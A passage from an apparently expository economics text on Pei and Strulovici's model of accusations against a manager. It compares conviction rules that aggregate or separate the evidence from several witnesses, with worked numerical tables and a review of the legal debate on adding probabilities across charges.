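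Ruth now learns nothing about Omar from her own experience, so Q₁ equals Q₀ and the gap between her cutoffs returns to b. The one-witness argument then applies to each report separately. By Theorem 2, the informativeness ratio of each report goes to infinity and the probability of any offence goes to zero.

The table compares the two rules at the same penalties, using the illustrative values above. The aggregate-rule columns describe equilibria in which the board convicts only if it receives two reports.

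| Penalty | Informativeness ratio, aggregate rule | At least one offence, aggregate rule | Informativeness ratio, separate rule | At least one offence, separate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,100 | 1.7 | 84% | 12 | 68% |
| 23,000 | 1.5 | 85% | 20 | 53% |
| 169,000 | 1.4 | 86% | 36 | 36% |

Under the separate rule, some managers threaten both subordinates. At a penalty of 5,100, fewer managers offend than under the aggregate rule, but these double offences make the average number of offences per manager slightly higher (0.87 against 0.84). Pei and Strulovici examine this trade-off in the 2021 version.

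After two reports, each threat has a probability of 0.9, and since the two are independent, the probability of at least one is 0.99. At a penalty of 23,000, the separate rule still requires the board to commit to acquitting more than 99 times in 100. If managers and subordinates expected it to convict more often, they would behave as they do under the aggregate rule.

### Managers of different character

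One argument for adding accusations together is that two accusations, each weak evidence about its own incident, may together reveal a good deal about the manager's character. This cannot happen in the basic model, because all managers have the same motives. Pei and Strulovici therefore add "virtuous" managers, who never offend, and call the others "opportunistic".

If the share of opportunistic managers is at least π*, the results under the aggregate rule stay the same. If it is lower, every opportunistic manager commits at least one offence, and some commit two. Suppose that 30 per cent are opportunistic and the threshold is 0.9. Two reports must then raise the odds of guilt from 3 to 7 to 9 to 1, which requires an informativeness ratio of 21. The reports help the board tell the two kinds of manager apart but deter nobody. The offence rate of 30 per cent is the worst possible, because the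 other 70 per cent never offend.

The two witnesses' experiences remain negatively correlated even here. If they were independent or positively correlated, the gap between the reporting cutoffs would be at least b, and a heavy penalty would make reports extremely informative. The board would then be more than 90 per cent sure of guilt after two reports and would always convict, which cannot happen when the penalty is heavy. With 70 per cent of managers virtuous, negative correlation also means that fewer than 3 managers in 100 threaten both subordinates. Under the separate rule, Pei and Strulovici again find that offences are independent and that the offence rate tends to zero.

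Real workplaces also have serial abusers. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, add a few "vicious" managers, who gain so much from abuse that the penalty does not deter them. The results still hold if such managers are rare enough. A subordinate abused by a vicious manager will probably assume the manager is an ordinary opportunist and expect the other subordinates to have nothing to report. Because most abusers are more careful, every victim of a serial abuser may reason this way and stay silent, and the abuser can escape punishment.

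### More witnesses, less information

If the manager has more than two subordinates, the board convicts under the aggregate rule with a heavy penalty only if all of them report. Pei and Strulovici explain why in the 2019 version. In a large group, somebody probably holds a grudge, so even an innocent manager is likely to face at least one report, and a single report cannot raise the probability of guilt to the threshold. If the board requires more reports, each witness depends more on the others, which makes the reports less informative. The board then needs still more reports, until it needs one from every subordinate. Pei and Strulovici keep this result in the 2024 version.

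Adding witnesses makes the reports as a whole less informative and raises the probability of an offence (Theorem 3 of the 2020 version). The theorem compares equilibria in which the manager treats all witnesses alike and all witnesses follow the same strategy. The manager still commits at most one offence, so the increase does not come from having more people to threaten. The next table shows the effect at a penalty of 5,100, with the same illustrative values.

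| Witnesses | Real offences reported | False reports | Informativeness ratio | Chance of an offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 0.5% | 11.7 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 6.7% | 1.66 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 11.3% | 7.0% | 1.62 | 84.7% |

Free-riding, in which each person leaves a costly task to the others, does not explain this. It would make people report less often as the group grew, but Pei and Strulovici prove that they report more often. In the table, even real victims are twice as likely to come forward when there is a second witness, but false reports increase about fourteenfold. Reports depend so little on whether an offence occurred that the board must convict more readily to keep managers from always offending, and this encourages people with grudges as well as victims to report.

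In this example, adding a second witness does almost all the damage. Adding a third changes little, so cutting a team from three to two would help little.

Pei and Strulovici show that, under the separate rule, any number of witnesses allows an equilibrium in which offences are independent, the probability of conviction is linear and, in the limit, there is no offending. For three or more witnesses, they do not show that every equilibrium has these properties.

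### The size of the penalty

Theorems 1 and 2 apply when the penalty is very large compared with the gain. If losing the job costs the manager €500,000, a penalty 23,000 times the gain makes each threat worth only about €22 to the manager. In the 2021 version, Pei and Strulovici defend this assumption for offences that bring brief gratification or a financial benefit that is small compared with the damage to a career. The assumption fits a manager who bullies people for amusement better than one who saves thousands in wages.

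The aggregate rule is less harmful at some intermediate penalties, where a single report can lead to conviction and offences become complements. But raising the penalty further for a manager who probably committed two offences does not help, because it gives managers another reason to stop at one, and stopping at one weakens the reports. A second offence that brings a smaller gain than the first has the same effect.

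### Grudges and retaliation

The 2020 results also depend on strong grudges being rare and on everyone facing the same harm from retaliation. In the 2021 version, that harm varies, so some people can report almost without risk. When the penalty is heavy, a report rarely leads to conviction, and these are the people who still come forward. They need only a mild grudge to make a false report, so a heavier penalty filters out false reports less effectively.

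The informativeness ratio under the separate rule then approaches a finite number, R. If Φ is the distribution of leanings and the wish to punish an offender has strength 1, R is the area under Φ to the left of 1 divided by the area to the left of 0. For a standard normal distribution, R is about 2.7. With a threshold of 0.9, the probability of each offence then tends to

0.9 / (0.1 × 2.7 + 0.9)

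or about 77 per cent, far from the zero in Theorem 2. If leanings vary only a fifth as much, R rises to about 12.5 and the probability falls to 42 per cent. If extreme grudges are so common that the area to the left of 0 is infinite, R is 1 and reports are uninformative under either rule.

When both rules use a threshold of 0.9 and R is 2.7, the separate rule therefore leads to more offending than the aggregate rule. Under the aggregate rule, the offence rate is close to 90 per cent, but no manager offends twice. The separate rule also convicts a smaller share of innocent people, so a fair comparison needs a different threshold for each rule.

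Another weakness of the aggregate-rule result is that the argument that one report cannot convict relies on a few people who accuse the manager whatever they have seen. Because of them, Ruth always has some chance that a second report will back up hers. Pei and Strulovici state Theorem 1 with a minimum penalty that does not depend on how many such people there are, but the illustrative example suggests that the minimum must depend on their number. With practically none of them and a penalty of 10 million, the aggregate rule has an equilibrium in which the board convicts after about one in 500 single reports and after every double report. Managers then offend with a probability of only 16 per cent, the same as under the separate rule. The 2021 version assumes that enough witnesses face almost no retaliation cost, so the prospect of a second report does not depend on people who accuse regardless.

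### Why witnesses speak, and when

Pei and Strulovici's witnesses care about the verdict and get no satisfaction from telling the truth. In an extension of the 2020 model, a victim gains d from reporting even if the board acquits. With two witnesses and a threshold of 0.9, the informativeness ratio under the aggregate rule cannot exceed

9c / (9c − 11d)

as long as d is below about 0.82c. If the satisfaction is worth a tenth of the retaliation cost, the ratio is at most 1.14, and if it is worth half, at most 2.6. Theorem 1 therefore survives a mild preference for honesty, but the formula sets no limit for people who value honesty almost as much as they fear retaliation.

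Caring about colleagues makes the problem worse. If Ruth also wants the board to punish a threat to Omar, her report depends more on whether she thinks the manager threatened him. Under the aggregate rule, she thinks this is less likely when the manager has threatened her. Punishing accusers when evidence later clears the manager does not solve the problem, because in the model it has the same effect as a larger b, and the gap between the cutoffs still shrinks to zero.

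Ruth may not know how many others could report the manager. Pei and Strulovici argue informally that this uncertainty strengthens their result. A manager who knows that few people could make a credible accusation has more reason to offend. Ruth can therefore take a threat as a sign that she has few potential allies.

In the basic model, everyone decides at once, but real accusers can wait for someone else to go first. Pei and Strulovici argue, without a formal proof, that the same forces still apply. If the board needs two reports and Ruth has kept silent, Omar has no reason to speak, whatever he has seen. If Ruth goes first, she still has to worry that he won't follow. Someone who joins after many others may not know how many reports the board requires.

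Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, model the timing of reports to explain why victims often delay their accusations. In their model, as Pei and Strulovici describe it, a criminal offends against each of two people with a fixed probability, and both victims and false accusers choose when to report. Because that probability is fixed, the criminal does not hold back to avoid a second report.

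Cheng and Hsiaw (2020), in *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the MeToo Era*, also study people who decide whether to report, but in their model a very large number of people receive signals about the same underlying facts, and the signals are independent conditional on those facts. By contrast, Ruth and Omar observe different acts by the same manager, who can choose to commit one and not the other. That choice causes the negative correlation under the aggregate rule.

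These equilibrium results all assume that people correctly predict how others will behave. Pei and Strulovici acknowledge that this assumption may fail just after a change in rules or social norms, and suggest that abusers before the #MeToo movement probably underestimated the consequences of an accusation. A board that switched to the aggregate rule might therefore see little change until managers learned that a lone report was harmless and victims learned not to expect support.

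### Cases with physical evidence

Pei and Strulovici confine their conclusions to cases that rest mainly on testimony and are hard to corroborate. Even a little independent evidence can overturn the result for the aggregate rule. If each threat has some chance of leaving a recording that proves it, whether or not anyone reports, the manager gains 1 from the threat and loses L if a recording turns up. The threat is therefore unprofitable once that chance exceeds 1/L. With a penalty of 23,000, one recording for every 20,000 threats would be enough to deter managers, even if the board ignored every uncorroborated report.

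## Which rule is best to announce, and when it needs commitment

With a threshold of 0.9, one in ten convicted managers is innocent under the aggregate rule. Under the separate rule, the share is only about 2 per cent if witnesses are as reliable as in the 2021 example (R = 2.7), because a manager who did not commit the offence in question may well have committed the other one. In the 2021 version, Pei and Strulovici compare the rules fairly by fixing the wrongful conviction share instead of the threshold. They ask what a designer with full commitment should announce to keep offences as rare as possible without letting that share exceed a cap.

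The answer depends on the varying retaliation costs of the 2021 version, which keep reports from becoming arbitrarily informative as the penalty grows.

### The designer's problem

The board announces a probability of conviction for each pattern of reports and keeps to it. It wants to minimise the expected number of threats per manager, subject to

Pr(the manager threatened nobody | conviction) ≤ cap

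Without the cap, the board could deter everyone by convicting only innocent managers, as in the one-witness example.

Pei and Strulovici keep the restriction that an extra report may never lower the chance of conviction. They also require that two patterns of reports carry the same chance of conviction if they lead to the same belief about what the manager did. Suppose the board gave Ruth's reports so much weight that managers never threatened her. Everyone would then know that any report from her was false, and under this second restriction the board would have to ignore it. Pei and Strulovici defend the restriction on legal grounds, since a verdict should not depend on something unrelated to guilt, but it leaves the designer with less than full commitment.

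Asking the witnesses for more detail would not help. The board could ask Ruth how strong her grudge is and how much she fears retaliation, but she almost always prefers one verdict and would give whichever answers made that verdict most likely.

### How truthful the witnesses are

The reporting cutoffs determine R, the limit of the informativeness ratio under the separate rule. The wish to punish an offender is again set to 1. A subordinate who faces a loss c from retaliation reports a real threat if their leaning towards acquittal is at most 1 − cK, and an imaginary one if it is at most −cK. The factor K is large when a report rarely leads to conviction.

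Someone who risks nothing by reporting has a cutoff of 1 for true reports and 0 for false ones. As the cost rises, both cutoffs fall at a steady rate. When K is large, almost everyone who reports has a very small cost, and within that narrow range all costs are about equally common. Averaging over these costs therefore means averaging over every cutoff below 1 for true reports and below 0 for false ones. This is why R compares the area under Φ, the distribution of leanings, to the left of 1 with the area to the left of 0.

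For a standard normal distribution, the areas are 1.083 and 0.399, so R is about 2.72. Pei and Strulovici call R a "structural truthfulness index". R describes the witnesses and does not depend on the conviction rule.

### The best rule under a cap

The cap enters the result through the odds of guilt that it requires among convicted managers:

l = (1 − cap) / cap

With a cap of 10 per cent, l is 9, or nine guilty managers for every innocent one. Theorem 1 of the 2021 version describes the best rule when the penalty is very large compared with the gain from an offence:

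- If R ≤ l/2 + 1, the board should convict only after two reports, and then only with some probability. The expected number of offences is close to 1 − cap.
- If R > l/2 + 1, the probability of conviction should be linear, so that two reports make it twice as high as one. The expected number of offences is then close to

[2l + R + 1 − √((R + 1)² + 4Rl)] / (1 + l)

The first figure follows from Pei and Strulovici's argument that reports become almost uninformative when conviction requires two of them. Convicted managers are then hardly more likely to be guilty than managers in general, so the cap can hold only if a fraction 1 − cap of all managers offend.

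Under the linear rule, the two offences are independent, and each report has an informativeness ratio of about R. Let p be the probability of each threat. Nearly all convictions follow a single report, because reports are rare and two together are rarer still. If Ruth is the one who reported, the conviction is wrongful only if the manager threatened neither her nor Omar, which has probability

[(1 − p) / (1 − p + Rp)] × (1 − p)

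In the online appendix to the 2021 version, Pei and Strulovici set the wrongful conviction share equal to the cap and derive the formula for 2p, the expected number of offences. For a cap of 50 per cent and standard normal leanings, p is about 0.19.

A board could also give the first report more weight than the second. Offences would then be complements, and managers would commit both or neither. The reports would be no more informative than under the linear rule, because the other witness is nearly always silent. At a cap of 50 per cent, managers would commit about 0.54 offences on average, more than under either of the other rules.

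The table applies the theorem's formulas to standard normal leanings.

| Cap on wrongful convictions | Offences per manager, two-report rule | Offences per manager, linear rule | Managers who offend, linear rule | Managers who offend twice, linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.12 | 80% | 31% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 66% | 17% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 54% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 34% | 4% |

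The linear rule stops being the best when the cap falls below about 23 per cent. It still leads to fewer offenders, but too many of them threaten both subordinates.

The changeover point is very sensitive to R. If leanings vary only a fifth as much, R is about 12.5 and the linear rule is better at any cap above roughly 4 per cent. The linear rule is better at a cap of 10 per cent only if R exceeds 5.5, and at 5 per cent only if R exceeds 10.5. A board would therefore need a good estimate of how common grudges are, which it is unlikely to have.

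The best rule also depends on how the board weighs double offences. Pei and Strulovici show that the same two kinds of rule remain best if the designer considers a double offence more than twice as bad as a single one, although the two-report rule then becomes more attractive. Based on the figures in the table, with a cap of 50 per cent, the linear rule is better until a double offence counts as about 5.6 single ones. A board that cared only about the number of offenders would prefer the linear rule at all four caps.

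In a January 2021 draft, Pei and Strulovici cap only wrongful convictions. They explain that convictions are so rare in the model that the share of acquitted people who are guilty is almost the same as the share of people who offend, which the designer is already trying to reduce. Reducing offences can still conflict with reducing the share of acquitted people who are guilty. At a cap of 20 per cent, the two-report rule leads to slightly fewer offences than the linear rule, but 80 per cent of acquitted managers are guilty, compared with 66 per cent under the linear rule. The March version therefore also considers a limit on mistaken acquittals.

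### When the evaluator would follow the rule anyway

Theorems 2 and 3 of the 2021 version concern an evaluator who cannot commit and decides by the probability of guilt once the reports are in. According to Theorem 2, such an evaluator produces the outcome of the two-report rule by applying the aggregate rule with a threshold of 1 − cap. By Theorem 3, the separate rule produces the linear outcome if the threshold π** satisfies

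cap = (1 − π**)²R / [(1 − π**)R + π**]

For a cap of 50 per cent and an R of 2.72, π** is about 0.38. Pei and Strulovici conclude that the best outcome under commitment can be approximately reached without commitment, as long as the evaluator's own standard is the aggregate rule when the two-report rule is best and the separate rule when the linear rule is best. This holds in every equilibrium that meets the two restrictions on the designer and in which no one is convicted without a report.

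A board that only wants to know whether the manager threatened anyone, with a cap of 10 per cent, applies the aggregate rule at 0.9. After two reports, the probability of at least one threat is exactly 0.9. The board is therefore willing to convict some managers and acquit others, as the best rule requires, so it has no commitment problem.

With a cap of 50 per cent, the same board applies a threshold of 0.5, but the linear rule is now best. If everyone expected the board to follow that rule, the probability of at least one threat would be 0.50 after one report and 0.62 after two. The board would then want to dismiss every manager who faced two reports, but the linear rule requires it to acquit nearly all of them. Once managers and subordinates foresaw this, they would behave as they do under the aggregate rule, and offences would rise from 0.37 to 0.50 per manager. On the theorem's figures,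 a board that cares whether the manager did anything at all needs commitment only when the linear rule is best.

A board that insists on a specific offence has the opposite problem. Under the two-report rule with a cap of 10 per cent, the probability that each reported threat occurred is only 0.45 after two reports, because a manager who threatened one subordinate left the other alone. To meet that cap with the separate rule, the board would need a threshold of 0.77, so it would acquit everyone whom the two-report rule sometimes convicts. To follow the two-report rule, it would have to commit in advance or leave the decision to an evaluator with a different standard.

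An evaluator without commitment has one advantage, which is that only one offence rate is stable when the evaluator decides by the probability of guilt, as in the one-witness example. The best announced rules leave managers indifferent between offending and abstaining, so the announced probabilities alone do not determine how many offend. Theorem 1 uses the most favourable outcome consistent with the announcement.

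### Fairness to the innocent

The cap limits the share of convicted managers who are innocent, but it does not guarantee that innocent managers are much safer than guilty ones. Pei and Strulovici find that under the aggregate rule, an innocent person's chance of conviction comes arbitrarily close to a guilty person's. If nine managers in ten offend, for example, the board could meet a cap of 10 per cent by convicting managers at random, because only about one in ten of those convicted would be innocent. An innocent manager would then be as likely to be convicted as a guilty one.

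They say that under the separate rule, by contrast, the difference between the two chances stays above zero. This must refer to relative chances, because all convictions become rare as the penalty grows. In absolute terms, an indifferent manager's first offence raises the chance of conviction by exactly the ratio of gain to penalty under either rule.

As an invented example, suppose retaliation costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1/6, leanings are standard normal and the penalty is 1,000 times the gain. Under the linear rule, about 10 per cent of threatened subordinates report, compared with 3.7 per cent of the others, and the board convicts after about 1.6 per cent of single reports. It convicts about 12 of every 10,000 innocent managers, 22 of every 10,000 who threatened one subordinate and 32 of every 10,000 who threatened both. A manager who threatens both is therefore 2.7 times as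 likely to lose the job as an innocent one.

### A doubt about the two-report figures

The claim that reports become uninformative under the two-report rule is convincing when everyone has the same retaliation cost. It does not seem to hold when, as the 2021 version assumes, some people can report almost without risk. If the reports were uninformative, Omar would be equally likely to report whether or not the manager had threatened Ruth. Ruth would then have no reason to expect less support after a real threat, and the informativeness ratio of her report would be R, not the 1 of an uninformative report.

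The reporting formulas in the 2021 version lead to a value in between. Let I be the informativeness ratio of each report and, as before, let Q₁ and Q₀ be the probabilities that Omar reports when the manager has and has not threatened Ruth. With a heavy penalty,

I = R × Q₁/Q₀ = R × (2 + l/I) / (2 + l)

The fraction Q₁/Q₀ measures how much a real victim is discouraged. The ratio I equals 1 only if R is 1. For standard normal leanings and a cap of 10 per cent, I is about 1.76, so the offence rate, l/(l + I), is 84 per cent rather than the 90 per cent in Theorem 2.

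When everyone faces the same retaliation cost, a heavy penalty leaves only people with extreme grudges willing to report. The cost they expect is large relative to their wish to punish an offender, so a slight difference in the support they expect cancels out the effect of a real threat. When the cost varies between people, those who still report have almost nothing to lose, and the same slight difference hardly affects them.

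This correction matters for the choice of rule. At the four caps in the table, the two-report rule would lead to 0.84, 0.68, 0.54 and 0.31 offences per manager, fewer than the linear rule in every case. A board that uses the aggregate rule would then have no reason to wish it had announced the linear one, even at a cap of 50 per cent. The linear rule can still lead to fewer offences if witnesses are more reliable. With an R of 12.5 and a cap of 10 per cent, it leads to 0.63 offences per manager, compared with 0.66 under the two-report rule.

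The fairness problem would also be smaller than Pei and Strulovici suggest. At a cap of 10 per cent, a manager who had threatened one subordinate would be 1.76 times as likely to be convicted as an innocent manager, close to the 1.86 times under the linear rule.

The 2024 version does not rely on this step. In its online appendix, Pei and Strulovici return to a single retaliation cost for all witnesses. As in the 2020 version, informativeness under the linear rule then grows without limit. The appendix contains no result about the best rule under a cap.

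If informativeness has no upper limit, the condition for the linear rule, R > l/2 + 1, holds at any cap once the penalty is heavy enough. A board that cares only whether the manager committed any misconduct would then always need commitment to achieve the best outcome. How much the board needs commitment therefore depends on whether some subordinates, such as those about to retire, can report the manager at almost no risk.

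## Verdicts that are non-monotone across similar cases

A board committed to the separate rule must sometimes acquit a manager who has almost certainly threatened someone and dismiss another who may well have threatened no one. Such verdicts are non-monotone, meaning that stronger evidence of guilt can lead to a more lenient verdict. People who know why the board chose its rule may accept these verdicts, but they look indefensible to anyone who only compares the two cases.

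### Almost certainly guilty, and acquitted

Pei and Strulovici give an extreme example in the 2020 version of their paper, with a conviction threshold of 50 per cent. Defendant 1 faces two accusers and may have committed either offence, but not both. Defendant 2 faces one accuser.

| | Offence against accuser 1 | Offence against accuser 2 | Offence against accuser 3 | At least one offence | Separate rule | Aggregate rule |
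|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant 1 | 49.5% | 49.5% | – | 99% | acquit | convict |
| Defendant 2 | – | – | 51% | 51% | convict | convict |

An evaluator who follows the separate rule would acquit 100 people like Defendant 1, although 99 of them are guilty of something, and convict 100 people like Defendant 2, although 49 of them are innocent. If the only question is whether someone did anything wrong, the evaluator makes 148 mistakes in 200 cases, compared with 50 under the aggregate rule.

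The gap is this wide because the two offences are mutually exclusive. If they were independent, with each still at 49.5 per cent, the probability that Defendant 1 was guilty of at least one would be about 74.5 per cent. The evaluator would still acquit the person more likely to be guilty, but the gap would be smaller.

### A second report that helps the accused

The separate rule can also produce odd results within a single case. As in the first example with Ruth, let six in ten subordinates report a real threat and one in twenty report an imaginary one. Suppose the board believes that 45 per cent of managers threaten only Ruth, 45 per cent threaten only Omar and 10 per cent threaten nobody. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

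| Who reports | Threat to Ruth | Threat to Omar | At least one threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth only | 94.9% | 3.3% | 98.2% |
| Ruth and Omar | 49.5% | 49.5% | 99.1% |

The bottom row corresponds to Defendant 1. If Ruth alone comes forward, a board that uses the separate rule with a threshold of 50 per cent dismisses the manager. If Omar then comes forward too, the board acquits, so a manager with one accuser benefits from a second. Omar's report makes it slightly more likely that the manager committed some misconduct, but because no manager threatens both subordinates, it also makes Ruth's report less likely to be true.

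Evidence in the manager's favour can backfire in the same way. Suppose both subordinates have reported, and the manager produces an alibi that rules out the threat to Ruth. The probability of a threat to Omar then rises from 49.5 to 98.2 per cent, and the board dismisses a manager whom it would have acquitted without the alibi.

Pei and Strulovici exclude such outcomes by assuming that an extra report never lowers the chance of conviction. A real board can't rule them out by assumption. If it holds these beliefs and applies the separate rule case by case, it will acquit on two reports and convict on one.

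### Different verdicts on the same evidence

In equilibrium, the board convicts only some of the managers who face the same reports. For example, two managers may each have one equally credible accuser, and only one of them loses the job. When the probability of guilt is exactly at the threshold, small differences between board members, or in how strict they feel that day, are enough to decide the case, so the board need not randomize deliberately.

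This randomness can also put cases in the wrong order. Under the linear rule, the board dismisses a manager with probability q after one report and 2q after two. Take one manager of each kind, and suppose the board dismisses exactly one of them. The chance that it dismisses the one with fewer reports is

q(1 − 2q) / [q(1 − 2q) + 2q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2q) / (3 − 4q)

which is about one third when q is small.

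When the penalty is heavy, a board that follows the aggregate rule also treats equal cases unequally, dismissing some managers who face two reports and keeping others. But it never dismisses anyone on a single report, so it cannot dismiss one manager after one report while keeping another after two.

### Which of these cases should arise

The two-defendant table takes the probabilities as given, and Pei and Strulovici call it a thought experiment. Their own model limits how often a case like Defendant 1's should occur. If the penalty is heavy and managers believe that the board will follow the separate rule, each manager's offences are uncorrelated, as Theorem 2 of the 2020 version states. Omar's report then does not change the probability of a threat to Ruth, so it cannot save the manager from conviction. Nor can anyone be 99 per cent likely to have committed one of two offences that each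 have a probability below one half.

Defendant 1 behaves like someone who expects the aggregate rule, under which managers stop at one offence. A board is therefore most likely to see such a case soon after it switches to the separate rule, while it is still judging conduct from before the change. The facts can also make two offences mutually exclusive under any rule. For example, two people might accuse the same manager of threatening them in different cities at the same hour.

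A milder conflict remains even when everyone believes in the rule. With a threshold of 50 per cent, each reported threat is 50 per cent likely to have happened in equilibrium. After two reports, the chance that the manager threatened nobody is 0.5 × 0.5, so the manager is 75 per cent likely to have threatened at least one person. After a single report, the figure is only a little above 50 per cent. Yet the linear rule requires the board to acquit nearly all managers, whether they have one report or two.

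For a board that minds both errors equally and only cares whether the manager threatened anyone, acquittal after two reports is therefore three times as bad as dismissal. For a general threshold π*, with errors weighted to match it, the loss from acquittal divided by the loss from dismissal is

(2 − π*) / (1 − π*)

At a threshold of 0.9, this ratio is 11. The separate rule is therefore hardest to keep to when the standard of proof is strictest, because if two reports each just reach a high threshold, the accused is very unlikely to be innocent of both.

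### If the board gives in

Suppose the board starts to dismiss every manager who faces two reports. Assume a threshold of 50 per cent and the illustrative values from the 2020 model (b = 1, c = 0.01, standard normal leanings and a penalty of about 23,000). While people trust the separate rule, about 1.5 per cent of threatened subordinates report, compared with 0.07 per cent of the others. Each threat brings the manager a benefit of 1 and raises the expected punishment by 1, so managers are indifferent about making it.

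This balance fails if the board always dismisses a manager after two reports. If subordinates keep reporting at the same rates, the first threat now adds 1.23 to the manager's expected punishment and a second adds 5.6, so no manager threatens anyone. Every report is then false, so the board stops dismissing managers and threats become worthwhile again, as in the one-witness example. Managers who resume making threats now choose only one victim.

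The table compares the outcome under a trusted separate rule with the equilibrium that the board reaches once everyone expects it to give in.

| | Board keeps to the separate rule | Board gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed after one report | 0.3% | never |
| Dismissed after two reports | 0.6% | 40% |
| Real threats reported | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| False reports | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| Informativeness ratio | 20 | 2.6 |
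| Managers who threaten anyone | 9% | 28% |
| At least one threat, given two reports | 75% | 50% |

The 75 per cent that tempted the board no longer holds, because it required managers to choose their victims independently and subordinates with grudges mostly to keep quiet. Both depended on the board's promise to acquit. The second column shows the equilibrium under the aggregate rule, where a heavier penalty would push the offence rate up towards 50 per cent.

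Pei and Strulovici describe the aggregate principle as a rule of punishment that people confuse with a social objective. An evaluator who wants to convict whoever is guilty of something may achieve that goal less well by using it as the rule for conviction. The damage may be much smaller if some witnesses can report at almost no risk, as in the 2021 version.

If the board gives in once and nobody hears of it, no harm follows. The harm comes from what later managers and subordinates expect, so in any single case the board can tell itself that an exception is harmless.

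### Doubts about the evaluator

Keeping to the rule can weaken trust too. Outsiders who don't know the rule have to guess why the board dismissed a manager with one accuser and kept a manager with two. An honest board that follows the linear rule produces this combination in about a third of the pairs in which it dismisses exactly one manager. If outsiders initially think that one board in ten protects its favourites, and that such a board would always decide this way, the probability they assign to bias rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Outsiders who thought the board was using the aggregate rule would be certain of bias, since under that rule an honest board would never dismiss anyone on a single report.

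Witnesses need to know how likely a report is to succeed, which is hard to learn in practice. In the example, a single report leads to dismissal about 0.31 per cent of the time. If subordinates think the chance is a tenth lower, at 0.28 per cent, the share of real victims who report falls from 1.5 to 0.6 per cent. The expected punishment for a threat then drops from 1 to about 0.4, which gives every manager a reason to offend. No one could correct the mistake from experience, because it would take the outcomes of more than 100,000 cases to tell 0.31 from 0.28 per cent with reasonable confidence. These values are extreme, as is the penalty, but the same difficulty arises wherever a rule relies on rare convictions.

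Ruth may also infer from acquittals after two reports that the board wants three. Pei and Strulovici mention uncertainty about the standard as one reason witnesses try to coordinate even when many have already spoken. Under a linear rule, they don't need to coordinate, because each report adds the same amount to the chance of dismissal. If witnesses misunderstand this and managers don't, fewer witnesses report, but their reports stay credible as long as managers still choose their victims independently. Reports become less credible when managers also believe that a lone report is harmless, because they then limit themselves to one victim.

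For managers, an acquittal after two reports is ambiguous. The separate rule nearly always requires it, but a board that never punished anyone would also acquit. A dismissal after two reports is just as ambiguous, because a board that had quietly switched to the aggregate rule would produce it more often.

Daughety and Reinganum (2019), in *Enforcement Malfeasance, Witness Participation, Crime, and Reform*, model how such doubts feed back into crime. Their evaluator is a chief prosecutor whose quality the public cannot observe. A good prosecutor wants to avoid convicting innocent people and checks before trial whether a witness will seem reliable, while a bad one mainly wants to win and does not check. If an unreliable witness testifies, the prosecutor loses the whole case.

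Someone who knows whether the suspect is guilty then decides whether to come forward. Daughety and Reinganum find that witnesses are more willing to come forward when they believe the prosecutor is good. If they believe the prosecutor is bad, more of them stay away, potential criminals see that conviction is less likely, and crime rises. Wrongful convictions also rise, because some of the missing witnesses could have cleared an innocent suspect.

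Citizens judge the prosecutor by the outcomes of past cases. A good prosecutor drops more cases before trial and loses fewer of those that go to court, so a long list of acquittals damages the prosecutor's reputation. In the example above, a board that always follows the separate rule acquits more than 99 in 100 reported managers, so it looks careless or corrupt to people who judge its record as these citizens would.

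The comparison is limited because the citizens in the model know how each type of prosecutor behaves, while the board's problem comes from people who don't know its rule or don't believe it. Daughety and Reinganum also assume that witnesses cannot lie, so true testimony is lost whenever a witness stays away. In Pei and Strulovici's model, some of the witnesses who stay away would have made false accusations.

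### Should evaluators add up charges?

Lawyers and philosophers argued about such cases well before anyone modelled the incentives. Pei and Strulovici trace the discussion to Cohen (1977) and Bar-Hillel (1984). The legal scholars Alon Harel and Ariel Porat make the most direct case for adding up charges. In *Aggregating Probabilities Across Cases*, they imagine a defendant charged with pickpocketing and rape, allegedly at different times and places. The probability of guilt on each charge is 0.9, and conviction requires 0.95. Courts would acquit on both charges, although the probability that the defendant committed neither crime is only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

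In *Aggregating Probabilities across Offences in Criminal Law* (2008), Harel and Porat argue that conviction in such a case would be just and efficient, and that under certain conditions it would also improve deterrence. The effect on deterrence is easy to see if the evidence is held fixed, because someone whose offences each leave evidence giving a 0.9 probability of guilt can commit any number of them without punishment if courts consider each separately. The same problem arises in civil law. In *Aggregation and Law* (2012), Porat and Posner point out that a plaintiff with two independent claims, each 40 per cent likely to be valid, usually loses both, even though the probability that at least one is valid is 64 per cent, enough to meet the usual civil standard.

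One objection is that the accused has a right to know what the verdict is for. Gardiner explains in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence* that the presumption of innocence requires the state to prove that the defendant committed all elements of the crime. If a court convicts someone of either pickpocketing or rape without determining which, the state has not proved all elements of either. Harel and Porat (2009), in *Criminal Responsibility for Unspecified Offenses*, accept that their proposal changes the presumption so that it protects the accused against the claim that they committed at least one offence, and no longer against each charge individually. The court would still have to choose a sentence, which is awkward when one charge is much graver than the other. A company board avoids that difficulty if it would dismiss the manager for either offence.

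Prosecutors could also exploit the rule by collecting weak charges. Five independent charges at 50 per cent each are enough to pass a threshold of 0.95, as are fourteen at 20 per cent. Harel and Porat propose restrictions to prevent this. Part of the answer is to account for dependence between charges, since those from a single source are rarely independent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a hostile investigator invented all the charges against an innocent person, the probability of at least one offence cannot exceed 90 per cent, however many charges there are.

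Adding up charges can also help the accused. Suppose a defendant faces two charges, each with a 0.96 probability of guilt, and the threshold is again 0.95. A court that treats the charges separately convicts on both. But the probability that the defendant committed both offences is only about 0.92, so a court that convicts only for the number of offences it is sure of would convict on one. Harel and Porat note that their approach can lead to fewer convictions for similar reasons. The effect depends on punishing people for each offence, so it does not arise in Pei and Strulovici's basic model, where the only decision is whether to convict at all.

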